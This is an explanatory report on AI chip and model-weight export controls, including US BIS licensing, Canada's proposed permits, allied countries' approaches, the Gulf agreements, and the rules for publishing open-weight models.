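The company can rent up to 333 B200s, or 3.3 percent of its cluster, to customers with a Chinese parent without exceeding the remote access limit of 12 million TPP. To rent them more, it needs a US license, and BIS reviews applications case by case. The limit also applies to a Chinese group's Canadian subsidiary. If the servers are already in place, the company renting out the chips has to apply, because BIS treats the change of use as a transfer.

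If the company signs a contract with a large Chinese tenant before the servers ship, the rule, read literally, would require a license for all 10,000 chips, not only the ones for that tenant. The company therefore has a reason to put such a tenant in a separate facility with no link to the main cluster.

Renting the cluster to a foreign tenant does not require a Canadian permit, since no listed goods or technology leave the country. The April proposal would control technology "specially designed or modified for the use of" the listed computers, so the company might need a permit to send the tenant unpublished engineering documents, but not to give the tenant a login.

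### Selling or moving the chips

The company will probably want to sell its B200s when it replaces them in a few years. A sale inside Canada needs no Canadian permit, because nothing is exported. But it needs a US license if the buyer has a Chinese parent company, even if the servers don't move.

If the company instead wants to move the servers to its own data center in Malaysia, it would need a US license for that destination as well as a Canadian permit. An American-owned competitor could send the same servers from Quebec to its own site in Malaysia without a US license if it met the reporting terms, but it would still need the Canadian permit.

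Sales to China are the hardest. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) allows case-by-case review only for exports from the United States, so a Canadian company would face a presumption of denial even for used H200s.

The table assumes complete eight-GPU servers, the Canadian list as it stood in June 2026, and no military use or listed parties.

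| Step | US license? | Canadian permit? |
|---|---|---|
| Canadian-owned company imports 10,000 B200s | No | No |
| Chinese-owned company imports them | Yes, presumption of denial | No |
| Rent 333 B200s to a company with a Chinese parent | No | No |
| Rent 334 or more | Yes, case-by-case review | No |
| Sell servers in Canada to a company with a Chinese parent | Yes, presumption of denial | No |
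| Send servers to the United States | No | No |
| Sell servers to a German-owned company in Germany | No | Yes |
| Move servers to the company's own site in Malaysia | Yes | Yes |
| Sell servers to a company in China | Yes, presumption of denial | Yes |
| Import replacement GPUs | No | No |

### Failed units and records

A cluster of this size needs a steady supply of spare parts. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100s, it recorded 148 interruptions from faulty GPUs and 72 from faulty GPU memory in 54 days. At the same rate, 10,000 GPUs would have about 900 such faults a year, although a restart fixes some of them.

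Each replacement is a new export to Canada, so the seller has to apply the rules in force on the day of shipment. The original order needed no license, but a spare GPU could need one if a Chinese group has since bought the company, or if the company has begun renting too many chips to Chinese customers.

Sending a broken GPU back to the United States requires no license or permit. Sending it to a repair center in Taiwan is a reexport, which needs no US license if the center has no Chinese parent but would need a Canadian permit under the April proposal. A broken chip may still be on the list, since the proposed TPP calculation uses the highest speed the manufacturer claims.

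US rules generally require companies to keep records of exports, reexports and transfers for five years, and Canadian law requires them to keep these records for six years after the end of the year they concern. The simplest policy is to keep everything for the longer period. The company should be able to trace each chip by serial number from purchase to disposal, and to show how much computing power it supplied to each customer and who owned that customer at the time. The November rule amended the record-keeping part of the EAR, so the company should review any policy written before then.

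### Canada's compute programs

In its 2026 budget, the federal government promised to help Canadian AI companies get access to 500 megawatts of "sovereign" computing capacity. *Canadian tech sees promise in federal government's 500-MW sovereign AI compute pledge* (Scott, 2026) puts Canada's existing AI data center capacity at 300 megawatts, citing the Boston Consulting Group. The government plans to use guarantees (backstops) and advance commitments to buy computing power (offtake agreements). Developers need large customers before they can borrow, and they prefer established foreign firms to start-ups with little cash. Sean Mullin, a former economic adviser to the prime minister, thinks the plan is meant to address the problem this creates for small start-ups. Scott expects the government to pool the start-ups' demand and guarantee that someone pays for the capacity.

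A B200 draws roughly 2 kilowatts, including cooling, so 500 megawatts would run about 250,000 of them, or 25 clusters like the one in Quebec. The AI Diffusion Rule would have allowed a Tier 2 country about 22,000 B200s over three years, which would draw about 44 megawatts. Canada can plan for 500 megawatts because the United States sets no quota on chips for Canada.

The C$1 billion AI Compute Access Fund helps companies pay their computing bills. Since November 2026, its subsidies have depended on who owns the cloud provider. The fund covers up to 80 percent of eligible costs from a Canadian-owned provider and up to 50 percent from a foreign company's Canadian subsidiary (McIntyre, 2026, *Ottawa just gave its clearest definition yet of sovereign AI*). In the fund's first phase, both kinds of provider qualified for 67 percent.

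To count as sovereign, a provider must be incorporated in Canada, have Canadian owners and decision-makers, and store and process its customers' data in the country. A start-up that gets the maximum subsidy rate pays 20 cents of each dollar charged by a Canadian-owned provider and 50 cents of each dollar charged by an American-owned one, so the Canadian provider could charge up to two and a half times as much before the start-up would save money by switching.

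Like the US headquarters test, the fund's subsidy rate is based on the ultimate owner rather than the local subsidiary. An American-owned data center in Quebec can buy B200s without a license, but its customers get only the lower subsidy.

### Does Canadian ownership reduce dependence on US licensing?

Supporters of the ownership test want public money to build up domestic companies and decisions about important infrastructure to be made in Canada. Vass Bednar of the Canadian Shield Institute, a think tank, called the fund's criteria the clearest definition so far. The institute wants similar criteria for federal contracts.

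Michael Geist, a law professor at the University of Ottawa, thinks the definition falls short, mainly on control over data. The US CLOUD Act can require a company to hand over data it stores abroad. *The Three Branches of Digital Sovereignty* (Geist, 2026) explains that whether the Act applies depends on the company's links to the United States and its control of the records, so it can apply to a Canadian-owned company with American operations. Geist also calls reliance on foreign chips, software and AI models largely unavoidable.

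The US Export Administration Regulations (EAR) apply to a B200 chip in Quebec whether Bell or Microsoft owns it, and either would need a license to sell it to a Chinese company. Canadian ownership offers some protection from other kinds of US pressure, because Washington can give orders directly to an American parent company but has less power over a Canadian operator without US business. When the US government made Anthropic cut off foreign nationals from two of its models in June 2026, a Canadian data center could have kept running open-weight models it had already downloaded.

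Canadian ownership could, however, be a disadvantage for licensing. The Secretary of Commerce can add countries to the list that now includes Malaysia and Brazil, and BIS has warned that it may downgrade countries that tolerate evasion. If Canada were added on the same terms, Canadian-owned data centers there would need licenses, while American-owned ones would be exempt. The providers that receive the highest government subsidy would then be the first to run short of chips. Nothing suggests that Washington is planning this, but a program meant to reduce dependence should allow for it.

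The chips already in Quebec would keep running under a new license requirement. If the company could get no replacements and every fault destroyed a GPU, it would lose about 9 percent of the cluster a year. Actual losses would be smaller. Missing the next generation of chips would hurt the company more, because competitors elsewhere would get several times as much computing power from the same electricity.

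Canada can protect its supply more directly by persuading the United States that chips sent to Canada will not end up in China. Some of the companies and researchers consulted on the April proposal warned that American firms might face limits on exports to Canada if Canada did not adopt matching controls. The Canadian government lists avoiding such limits among the benefits of the new permit requirement.

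Using Canadian-designed chips would not necessarily avoid US export controls. Tenstorrent, a chip designer founded in Toronto, has been lobbying the government for data center funding and sovereign AI contracts. If a Canadian company designs a processor that meets the 3A090 thresholds and has TSMC make it, the foreign direct product rule still applies US law to that processor.

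## How other allied and partner countries control AI chips

Canada now relies mainly on US law to control AI chips but has proposed its own permit requirement. Like Canada, other governments can leave their companies to obey US export law, adopt a matching control so that their own officials decide on licenses, or act against diversion at home with customs checks, permits and prosecutions.

Most places combine these approaches. For example, a German company that owns B200s must follow US reexport rules whether or not German law also covers the chips. The table lists each place's main approach and most important legal instrument.

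| Place | Main approach | Instrument and date | Own control on finished AI chips? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Netherlands | Matching control | Regulation on chipmaking equipment, September 2023 | Only through the EU list |
| Japan | Matching control | Order on 23 types of chipmaking equipment, July 2023 | Some, under changes planned for May 2025 |
| European Union | Matching control | Update of the dual-use list, November 2025 | Some |
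| United Kingdom | Matching control | Amendment to the Export Control Order, April 2024 | No, the amendment covers equipment and technology |
| Taiwan | US law, plus its own blacklist | Listing of Huawei and SMIC, June 2025 | Mainly by recipient |
| South Korea | US law | US control on high-bandwidth memory, December 2024 | No separate category in its Wassenaar-based list |
| Malaysia | Local enforcement | Permit rule under the Strategic Trade Act, July 2025 | Yes, for chips of US origin |
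| Singapore | Local enforcement | Fraud charges under the Penal Code, February 2025 | The charges do not depend on one |
| UAE | US law | US approval of named recipients, July 2026 | Terms come from Washington |
| Saudi Arabia | US law | US approval for the company Humain, November 2025 | Terms come from Washington |
| Indonesia, Thailand, Brazil | US law | US license requirement, November 2026 | Terms come from Washington |

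Companies abroad can comply with US export law without any action by their local government. In May 2026, BIS confirmed that companies with a Chinese parent need a license wherever they are. Mondaq gave Singapore, the UAE and Malaysia as examples, and none of them had to pass a law for the requirement to apply. Relying on companies to comply works because a reseller in Kuala Lumpur, for example, wants to keep buying from Nvidia. It works badly against a reseller who plans to make one large sale and disappear, because local customs officers generally can't stop a shipment that breaks only US law.

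### Chipmaking equipment in the Netherlands and Japan

The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which print the finest patterns on the most advanced chips. Japan's Tokyo Electron, Nikon and Screen make other essential tools. Neither country designs processors that compete with Nvidia's, so they can influence China's AI chip production only through the machines a Chinese foundry would need.

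The United States imposed its own equipment controls in October 2022 and then pressed both governments to follow. American toolmakers had an interest in this because a Chinese factory that could not buy from Applied Materials might buy from Tokyo Electron. The three governments reached an unpublished understanding in January 2023. Japan began requiring licenses for 23 types of equipment that July, and the Netherlands followed in September with a regulation covering ASML's more advanced deep ultraviolet machines. The Dutch government had already kept ASML from shipping any extreme ultraviolet machines to China.

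The Dutch and Japanese rules do not name China. The Dutch rules require a license for every destination outside the European Union, and the Japanese rules make exports easier to 42 countries and regions that do not include China. Both governments can therefore describe the controls as ordinary security policy and approve a sale that the United States would refuse.

The main reason for a country to adopt a matching control is that it can free its companies from US licensing. In October 2023 BIS extended US licensing to two older ASML machines, the 1970i and 1980i, if they contained any American parts and were going to certain advanced Chinese factories. The Netherlands added both models to its own control list in September 2024, so ASML could apply to the Dutch government instead. In December 2024 BIS widened its foreign direct product rule for chipmaking equipment and exempted Japan and the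 Netherlands, but not South Korea, Taiwan, Singapore or Malaysia.

The Dutch equipment regulation does not cover finished AI chips. Japan's original 23 controlled items did not include them either, but in January 2025 the trade ministry announced that it would add some advanced chips and more equipment from late May.

### Taiwan and South Korea as producers

TSMC in Taiwan makes most of the world's advanced AI processors, and two South Korean companies, SK Hynix and Samsung, make most of the high-bandwidth memory. If Taiwan or South Korea wanted to cut off Chinese buyers, its own law would matter more than any European country's. But both governments have mostly let their companies follow US rules.

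TSMC has restricted sales to Chinese customers in response to US controls, without orders from Taiwan's government. It stopped making chips for Huawei in September 2020, when a US rule took effect. In November 2024, after Huawei had apparently obtained TSMC dies through another customer, BIS sent TSMC an is-informed letter, and the company suspended shipments of advanced AI chips to customers in China.

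Taiwan added Huawei and the Chinese foundry SMIC to its list of restricted buyers in June 2025, so Taiwanese exporters now need the government's permission to send either company strategic goods. Taiwan also treats the process technology for chips at 14 nanometers and below much like a national secret, and an engineer who takes it to a foreign company can go to prison. Taiwan's general control list follows the European Union's, even though it belongs to none of the international export control groups.

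South Korea's list of strategic items follows those of the international export control groups, and a separate law protects Korean know-how by requiring approval before a company transfers certain memory chip technology abroad. The limits on selling high-bandwidth memory to China come from BIS, which applied them to Korean factories through the foreign direct product rule in December 2024.

South Korea has no matching control, so it had less to offer in negotiations with the United States than the Netherlands and Japan did. Samsung and SK Hynix run large memory factories in China that depend on American tools. At the end of 2025, BIS replaced their standing authorization with annual approvals, so the Korean government has to lobby BIS to keep the factories supplied. A matching law might not have prevented this, since the United States would still control its own tools.

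### Why Wassenaar did not adopt the chip controls

The Wassenaar Arrangement would be the natural place to set a common rule. Its members include Russia but not China, and all of them must agree to any change to the control lists. Since Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, most other members have used export controls to keep advanced chips from it. Russia therefore has little reason to help them improve the controls, and it has blocked many of their proposals.

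Even without Russia, the Wassenaar Arrangement would be poorly suited to slowing China's AI development. Its Cold War predecessor, CoCom, let each member veto another's sales to the Soviet bloc. When Western governments replaced CoCom with Wassenaar in 1996, they gave up the veto and brought Russia in. Members also agreed in Wassenaar's founding document not to direct the arrangement against any state or group of states. They share control lists, but each decides for itself whether to grant a license, so even a unanimous vote to list the H100 would not have stopped one member from approving sales to Shanghai.

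Wassenaar can also be slower than BIS to change its controls. It normally updates its lists once a year, after long technical talks, while BIS has revised its chip rules at least once every year since 2022.

Governments that agreed with each other got around the deadlock by settling the technical wording informally and then each putting it into their own law. Spain did so in 2023 for several new technologies, including quantum computers, and France, the United Kingdom, Canada and Japan followed in 2024. In September 2024, the United States adopted many of the same entries and created a license exception for countries with equivalent controls, such as Japan and the United Kingdom. A government that copied the list could then expect easier trade in the listed goods.

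These parallel lists mostly cover quantum computers, chipmaking tools and the technology for gate-all-around transistors. The American exception does not cover AI chips, so a country that copies 3A090 is still not exempt from the US rules on those chips.

A drawback of separate national controls is that nobody keeps them the same. Canada's proposed control on AI chips, for example, would leave out the A100, which the US rules cover.

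### The United Kingdom and the European Union

The UK amended its Export Control Order in April 2024 to add quantum computers, cryogenic chips, certain electron microscopes and the technology for gate-all-around transistors, but it did not add AI accelerators as a class. British exporters may still need a license for unlisted goods with a military end use, and since May 2022 that rule has covered exports to China.

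A complete AI server may need a British export license, because the UK control list includes the Wassenaar entry on computing speed. Under Canada's controls, that entry probably covers a server with eight B200 chips. The EU, Japanese and South Korean lists also draw on it.

The European Union has a single dual-use list, but member states issue the licenses and may add national controls for reasons of public security. The Dutch used this power to control exports of ASML's chipmaking machines. By 2024 several member states had their own lists, so an exporter facing a strict rule in one country might ship from another, which is the same problem the US government complains about worldwide. EU law allows member states to require a license for items on another member's list, but does not oblige them to.

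The European Commission normally changes the EU's export control list to match decisions in the international groups. But its update that took effect in November 2025 also included controls that most Wassenaar members had supported but could not adopt without consensus. The additions covered quantum computers, chipmaking equipment and what the Commission described as advanced computing integrated circuits and electronic assemblies. EU law therefore covers some finished chips as well as chipmaking tools, but exporters have to check the European entry because it may not match the US entry, 3A090.

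A German company needs no EU license to ship a listed server to Poland, because nearly all dual-use goods move freely within the EU. It can usually ship one to Canada, Japan or the United States under a general authorization. A sale to Malaysia requires an individual German license and, since November 2026, a US one.

### Malaysia's permits and Singapore's prosecutions

On July 14, 2025, Malaysia began requiring a permit for the export, transshipment or transit of high-performance AI chips of US origin. The government relied on a clause in its Strategic Trade Act of 2010 that covers goods not on the country's control list. Anyone who knows or suspects that such an item will be misused must notify the authorities at least 30 days before it leaves.

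Malaysia's permit rule gave its customs officers grounds under Malaysian law to stop a diverted server. But the rule relies on exporters to apply for a permit when chips leave the country, which smugglers don't do. It also didn't restrict Chinese companies from renting chips inside Malaysia, which was legal and happened on a much larger scale than the proven smuggling.

The permit rule also did not tell Malaysia's government who had the chips. On December 1, 2026, the trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, told parliament that Malaysia had asked the United States for the names of companies importing advanced Nvidia chips. According to The News International's *Malaysia asks US for Nvidia AI chip importers list* (2026), he asked how Washington could expect Malaysia to enforce the rules without knowing who the importers were. His objection is reasonable, because AI servers arrive as ordinary computers,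 while Nvidia and the server makers know at least the first buyer. The new US licenses will also give BIS the names of most recipients in Malaysia. US law generally keeps license applications confidential, but the Secretary of Commerce can release information from them in the national interest.

Singapore's prosecutors have instead used fraud law. In February 2025 they charged three men with fraud for allegedly lying to server suppliers about who would use the equipment. The servers may have contained Nvidia chips, and some went on to Malaysia. Because the charges concern the alleged lie, the court does not have to enforce US export law or decide whether an export broke it.

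This fits Singapore's general position that it enforces multilateral controls and its own laws but is not obliged to enforce another country's unilateral controls. However, fraud law does not help if the supplier knew where the servers were going, because it protects only suppliers who were deceived.

Indonesian officials raided the local office of Megaspeed, the Singaporean cloud company suspected of passing Nvidia chips to Chinese firms, as part of an inquiry the FBI had requested. *Singapore defends status as a ‘trusted business hub’* (Ang, 2026) cites a report that the officials found unused server racks with the chips missing.

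### The Gulf agreements

The UAE and Saudi Arabia have money, cheap energy and plans for very large data centers, but no companies that could supply the AI chips. They have obtained chips through agreements with the US government.

In May 2025 the UAE reached a preliminary agreement to import hundreds of thousands of Nvidia chips. It promised to align its security rules more closely with American ones, including protections against diversion, and to fund data centers in the United States at least as large and powerful as those it builds at home. In November 2025 the Commerce Department approved exports of up to the equivalent of 35,000 Nvidia GB300s each to G42 in the UAE and Humain in Saudi Arabia, provided they met security and reporting requirements. If each GB300 is counted at the B300's total processing performance (TPP) of 60,000, each approval allowed up to 2.1 billion TPP, more than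 two and a half times what the AI Diffusion Rule would have allotted to a Tier 2 country over three years.

The July 2026 rule went further for the UAE by letting approved recipients, including G42, receive chips without a license. Squire Patton Boggs' *US Extends EAR Enhanced Favourable Treatment to the UAE* explains that the rule widened access to license exceptions but did not abolish licensing, and that BIS must approve the recipients by name. News coverage made the change sound broader than this. For MGX, a UAE investment company, BIS promised only to review applications favorably.

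The reasons BIS gave for moving the UAE to a different country group include the UAE's commitment to effective export controls, its status as a major defense partner and its role in the US war with Iran, according to Baker McKenzie. *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment* (Freifeld, 2026) reports that the UAE is the only country in the group that does not belong to the multilateral export control regimes. Israel and Saudi Arabia are not in the group.

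Senator Elizabeth Warren objected that the royal behind G42 and MGX had secretly bought 49 percent of World Liberty Financial, the Trump family's crypto company, and cited reported concerns about diversion to China. Officials had also disagreed over licenses for G42, partly because the company might serve Chinese customers. A former Commerce official told Freifeld that the new arrangement leaves no room for that debate. Critics inside the government could previously object to each application, and license-free access removes most of those chances.

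AI chips exported to Saudi Arabia still need US licenses. Humain, which belongs to the kingdom's sovereign wealth fund, announced an 84-megawatt expansion with Nvidia in October 2026. The National's *Saudi Arabia's Humain expands Nvidia deal with 84MW AI computing plan* (2026) reported that 50 megawatts of it would serve an unnamed US customer. Having a US customer makes it less likely that a Chinese company will use the chips, but chips that a Saudi company receives still need a license.

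### How the five added countries responded

The five governments have mostly asked how to get chips under the November 2026 license requirement, and none has announced that it will defy the rule.

Singapore's ministries said they were exploring with US authorities how to arrange "trusted access" for Singaporean companies, according to AsiaOne's *US chip export control* (2026). BIS could follow the UAE precedent and approve Singaporean companies by name. Singapore also said it did not condone companies that use their association with Singapore to get around other countries' laws, including export controls. This is more supportive of US law than its older position, but Singapore still promises action only against those who break its own laws.

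Thailand's vice minister for commerce, Kirida Bhaopichitr, said the country did not want to be a transshipment hub and would look more closely at data centers. Indonesia asked its industry about the likely effects on operations and investment.

Malaysia has done the most and taken the clearest position. On November 18, Johari told data centers to comply and said the government would inform all 117 approved projects of the requirements. He also said Malaysia had received no evidence of illegal reexports by data center tenants, adding, "We cannot simply accuse" (AsiaOne, *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules*, 2026). A day later, a deputy minister announced a review of chip shipments with help from customs and enforcement agencies (Alhadjri and Zain, *Malaysia to review AI chip shipments for illegal re-exports, says deputy minister*, 2026). After Washington blacklisted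 Megaspeed and six affiliates, Malaysia ordered data center operators not to host them, lease them capacity or do business with them, so operators must now follow a Malaysian order as well as US law.

Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim told parliament on December 1 that Malaysia would accept US conditions on American companies but not similar ones on companies from China or elsewhere that want to invest and make chips for their own markets. The Straits Times' *Malaysia agrees to US chip export rule for American firms* (2026) quotes him describing a condition that chips American companies make in Malaysia may go only to the United States. This condition is separate from the November license requirement, which covers advanced chips entering Malaysia. Anwar was describing negotiations, so the condition may belong to a wider trade deal. In an agreement signed in October 2025, Malaysia had already promised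 to cooperate on export controls and keep its companies from undermining American controls.

Brazil is the only Latin American country of the five. The Brazilian Report's *Washington makes Brazil ask permission for AI chips* (2026) notes that the rule does not explain why it includes Brazil, and suggests that the most likely reason is TikTok's planned data center at the port of Pecém. If so, the outcome is slightly strange, because the remote access rule's exception for recommendation software suits TikTok well, but chips going to Brazil still need a license.

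The Brazilian government said it was assessing the effects. Queiroz (2026), in *EUA restringem venda de chips ao Brasil*, expects the requirement to affect a supercomputer that the federal government wants to buy, as well as private data centers that Brazil has encouraged through its Redata program. The exemption for American-owned companies does not apply to purchases by the Brazilian government.

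### What Washington threatens

In the November rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security warned that the Commerce Department will monitor countries that "tolerate evasion" and consider consequences such as restricting their exports to the United States, adding license requirements for advanced chips and lowering their status in the US export control system. The department may also add the foreign companies and people involved to the Entity List or temporarily ban exports to them.

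Import restrictions would probably hurt Malaysia most. Its semiconductor trade with the United States is worth 233 billion ringgit, according to The News International, and most of that trade is unrelated to AI servers. A lower country-group status could also affect many goods other than AI chips, because country groups determine which license exceptions exporters may use.

The standard is loose. A government that takes bribes from smugglers tolerates evasion, but it is unclear whether one with 117 data center projects and no list of chip importers does too. Malaysia's request for names seems partly meant to settle that question in advance, since a US refusal to share them would make it harder to blame Malaysia for failing to find the chips.

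### Whose law should apply

Allied governments objected to the United States imposing its law abroad long before the AI chip controls. In 1982 the Reagan administration tried to stop European companies from supplying a Soviet gas pipeline with equipment based on American technology. The European Community called this a breach of international law, Britain ordered companies to fulfill their contracts, and Reagan lifted the ban within five months. The EU still has a statute that forbids European companies to obey certain American sanctions on Cuba and Iran. It has not extended the statute to the chip controls, which suggests that European governments object less to the aim of these controls or have more to lose by opposing them.

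The chip rules are easy to criticize. A Malaysian company that buys a server made in Taiwan and installs it in Johor can need the US government's permission to change tenants. The exemption for American-owned companies in the five countries makes the rules harder to defend, because it looks like an advantage for Microsoft over its local competitors. BIS can answer that it has far more power over an American parent company if chips go missing, but this does little to help a Malaysian operator with a clean record.

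The US government responds that separate national rules would move the trade to whichever country had the weakest. Megaspeed's group had companies in Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand and Indonesia, and a buyer with companies in four countries can use the one with the loosest checks. A permit rule in Malaysia alone would encourage smugglers to ship through Thailand. Southeast Asian governments can't easily solve this among themselves because each also wants the investment. Eco-Business' *The US-China AI chip war* adds that they have to prevent diversion while deciding how closely to tie their technology to the US or China.

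For physical chips, the reply is fairly convincing, because servers are easy to move, the Wassenaar Arrangement cannot act, and only the US government has both the information and the leverage to follow a chip through several countries. But it is an argument for a common minimum standard, and the United States keeps changing its own. A country that had copied the 2023 US policy into law would have had stricter rules than the United States in January 2026, when BIS opened the way for H200 sales to China.

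The reply is much weaker for rented computing power, because the largest gap in the controls is in the United States. A data center in Johor needs a US license to rent 2,000 H100s to ByteDance but one in Virginia does not, and Malaysia could fairly object to the difference.

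## Whether publishing open-weight models needs a license

As of December 2026, no US rule requires a license to publish an AI model's weights, regardless of the model's size or ability. A US developer can post them on a public website without asking the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), even though anyone, including people in China, can then download them.

A developer can check a particular release in four steps:

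1. Can anyone get the weights and pass them on? If so, they count as published and the EAR does not apply to them.
2. If not, does the control list cover them? It has had no entry for model weights since November 19, 2026, so an ordinary language model falls into EAR99, the class for items that are subject to the EAR but have no entry of their own.
3. Who will receive the unpublished weights, and for what? EAR99 items need a license mainly for embargoed countries, barred recipients and uses such as weapons programs.
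4. Has BIS sent the developer an is-informed letter about the model?

| Action in December 2026 | US export license? |
|---|---|
| Post weights publicly, free for anyone to copy | No |
| Send unreleased weights to a German partner under a confidentiality agreement | No |
| Send unreleased weights to an unlisted Shanghai company for a shopping chatbot | Probably not |
| Send unreleased weights to Huawei | Yes |
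| Send unreleased weights to North Korea | Yes |
| Adapt a published model for a Chinese missile program | Yes |
| Post weights after BIS has sent a letter that covers them | Disputed |

US export rules now restrict chips much more tightly than weights. BIS applies a presumption of denial to license applications for shipping B200s to a Shanghai company, but the same company could probably receive the closed weights of a model trained on thousands of B200s without a license. American labs don't sell such weights because they are the labs' most valuable property. BIS could also stop a sale with a letter.

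### What counts as published

Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *§ 734.7 Published*, unclassified technology or software is published once the public can get it "without restrictions upon its further dissemination". Posting it on a public website is enough, as is placing it in a public library, handing it out at a conference that interested members of the public can attend, or selling it by subscription to anyone who wants one.

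Many open-weight models come with a license agreement, and its terms can affect whether the weights count as published. Meta's license for Llama 3.1 requires very large companies to ask for permission and forbids certain uses, but it lets people pass the weights on if they include the agreement. Those terms limit use rather than dissemination, so the weights probably count as published. In February 2023, Meta gave its first LLaMA model only to researchers it had approved and did not let them share it, but someone leaked it within about a week. The regulation does not address leaks, so it is unclear whether a leaked model legally counts as published.

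If a developer tries to be careful by forbidding users to share the weights with anyone in China, the exclusion might no longer apply, because that license term restricts dissemination. This has little effect while weights are EAR99, but it would have mattered a great deal for a model on the control list.

The regulation has two exceptions, neither of which covers ordinary AI models. Some published encryption software stays under the EAR, as do files posted online that a 3D printer or computer-controlled machine tool can use directly to make a firearm or its frame. BIS added the firearm exception in 2020, which shows that it can bring a particular kind of published file back under its rules.

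### Sharing weights before release

Developers often share a model with outsiders before publishing its weights. They may send the weights to a cloud company in Japan that will host the model on launch day, or to a British laboratory that tests for dangerous abilities. Because the weights are still unpublished, sending them abroad is an export even if the developer plans to publish them the following week.

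The exclusion lets an author send an unpublished manuscript, dataset or algorithm to foreign co-authors, journal reviewers, conference organizers or researchers doing fundamental research, if the author intends it to become public once accepted. A file of weights could qualify as "some other representation of knowledge", which the exclusion also covers, but a hosting company is not one of these recipients.

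A university may not need this provision, because the EAR does not apply to results of fundamental research that the researchers intend to publish, according to the Code of Federal Regulations' *"Technology" or "software" that arises during, or results from, fundamental research* (2023). Fundamental research is work whose results scientists ordinarily share widely, and which the researchers have not agreed to keep secret for commercial or national security reasons. A company that keeps its weights secret until launch would have trouble meeting that definition.

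The public does not have the weights until the upload is complete, which raises the question of whether the upload itself needs a license. An older set of official questions and answers in the Code of Federal Regulations, *15 C.F.R. Supplement No. 1 to Part 734*, resolved this in the publisher's favor, stating that the EAR does not cover technology "made public by the transaction in question". It gave the example of a scientist who sends a paper on a controlled subject to a foreign journal.

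### The model-weight control of January 2025

The AI Diffusion Rule created the first US export control on model weights, according to Steptoe's *Trump Administration Charts New Path on AI Export Controls*. A new entry, ECCN 4E091, covered the weights of closed models trained with 10²⁶ or more operations. Exporters would have needed a license to send these weights to any country, though companies based in the 18 Tier 1 countries could have received them under an exception if they met security conditions. The Bureau of Industry and Security would have reviewed license applications for other recipients with a presumption of denial.

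BIS set the threshold at 10²⁶ operations because smaller models were already on computers all over the world, and foreign developers could supply them too. Government experts expected the next generation of models to make dangerous activities considerably easier, and BIS believed that generation would begin at about that threshold.

The entry also covered models made abroad. BIS wrote a new foreign direct product rule that treated model weights as the product of the data center where they were trained. If a French company had trained a closed model above the threshold in Paris on Nvidia chips, the weights would have been subject to the EAR, and the company would have needed a US license to send them to an Indian customer. Fine-tuning the model afterward on chips from another country would not have changed this.

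Because 4E091 classed weights as technology, letting a foreign employee handle them could have been a deemed export. BIS exempted people who worked for companies based in the United States or another Tier 1 country, because the leading labs employ many foreign researchers. It also warned American cloud companies to ask questions if the US subsidiary of, say, an Indian company trained a model above the threshold on their servers, because the subsidiary might send the finished weights to its parent.

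A developer might have tried to stay under the threshold by training a small model on the answers of a large one, a form of distillation. BIS wrote a counting rule for this:

- If more than 10 percent of the training operations used unpublished data from one model, the developer had to count the operations that model used to generate the data.
- If that model's own weights were also unpublished, the developer had to count the operations used to train it as well.

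For example, a model trained with 10²⁵ operations, mainly on the output of a closed model trained with 2 × 10²⁶, would have counted as using at least 2.1 × 10²⁶ operations, more than twice the threshold. If the data had come from a published model, the developer would have added only the operations used to generate it.

### The exemptions for open and weaker models

ECCN 4E091 did not cover published weights. When the Bureau of Industry and Security wrote the rule, it knew of no open-weight model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and it judged that the best open models were weaker than the best closed ones. It concluded that the benefits of open weights outweighed the risks "for now". Small research groups used open-weight models to study safety and defend against cyberattacks, and small companies had built leading translation services on them.

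People who modified an open model could also keep their version closed and still be exempt if they had used no more than 2.5 × 10²⁵ additional operations. (The introduction to the rule gives 2 × 10²⁵, but the control list entry gives the larger figure.) For example, if a company had used 2 × 10²⁵ operations to adapt an open model trained with 9 × 10²⁵, the adapted model would have been exempt even though the total of 1.1 × 10²⁶ was over the threshold.

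Closed models no better than the best open one were also exempt, since equally capable models were already public. BIS proposed to estimate how many operations it would take to train a model as capable as the best published one, using the most efficient published methods. A closed model trained with fewer operations than that would need no license. If someone had published a model that took 3 × 10²⁶ operations to match, the effective threshold for closed models would have tripled to that number. BIS specified that this estimate should not fall as methods improved, so open releases could only loosen the control.

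The test was flawed because it compared the number of operations used to train models rather than the models' abilities. An inefficient developer could have used 5 × 10²⁶ operations to train a closed model that was worse than the best open one, and would still have needed a license to export it.

*The Open Weight Paradox*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, argues that the exemptions made the control largely symbolic. The criticism is fair if the aim was to keep powerful models out of China by every route, since a developer that could not sell its weights to one bank in India could still publish them for anyone to download. But BIS was mainly trying to prevent theft of the best closed models, and the exemptions make sense for that purpose because anyone can already download published weights, while closed weights stored in a data center in India could be stolen.

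BIS never enforced the control, and the remote access rule of November 19, 2026 removed 4E091 from the control list, according to Morrison Foerster.

### How two open models compare with the threshold

Meta published Llama 3.1 405B in July 2024, and for some time it was the largest open-weight model with a detailed public account of its training. It has 405 billion parameters and learned from about 15.6 trillion tokens:

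6 × (4.05 × 10¹¹) × (1.56 × 10¹³) ≈ 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations

That is 38 percent of the threshold of 10²⁶ operations, so 4E091 would not have covered the model even if Meta had kept it closed. Meta would have had to train a model of that size on about 41 trillion tokens to reach the threshold.

Newer open models often use less computation. GLM-5, which the Chinese company Zhipu released in February 2026, is among the larger open-weight models of that year with public figures. It has 744 billion parameters but uses only about 40 billion for each token, and it learned from 28.5 trillion tokens:

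6 × (4 × 10¹⁰) × (2.85 × 10¹³) ≈ 6.8 × 10²⁴ operations

This covers only the initial training, and later reinforcement learning could add a good deal. Even so, GLM-5 took less than a fifth of Llama's training compute and is a much better model, particularly at programming. BIS had called training compute a reasonable proxy for ability, but the evidence it relied on assumed a fixed model architecture. A threshold of 10²⁶ operations would have missed models in 2026 that were much more capable than those that worried BIS in 2024.

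### What can still catch a publisher

Posting weights is legal under the EAR, but publishers usually also answer questions, fix bugs and sell support, and they sometimes adapt the model for a customer. Their unpublished code and technical advice can still be subject to the EAR. A developer exports nothing when Huawei downloads its public model, but its engineers would need a license to send Huawei unpublished code that makes the model run faster on Ascend chips, because Huawei is on the Entity List.

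The rules on support for weapons programs and military intelligence are stricter, because they can apply even if everything an American supplies is public. Publishing a model for anyone to use is not support for a particular program, but helping a missile designer in China fine-tune it would be.

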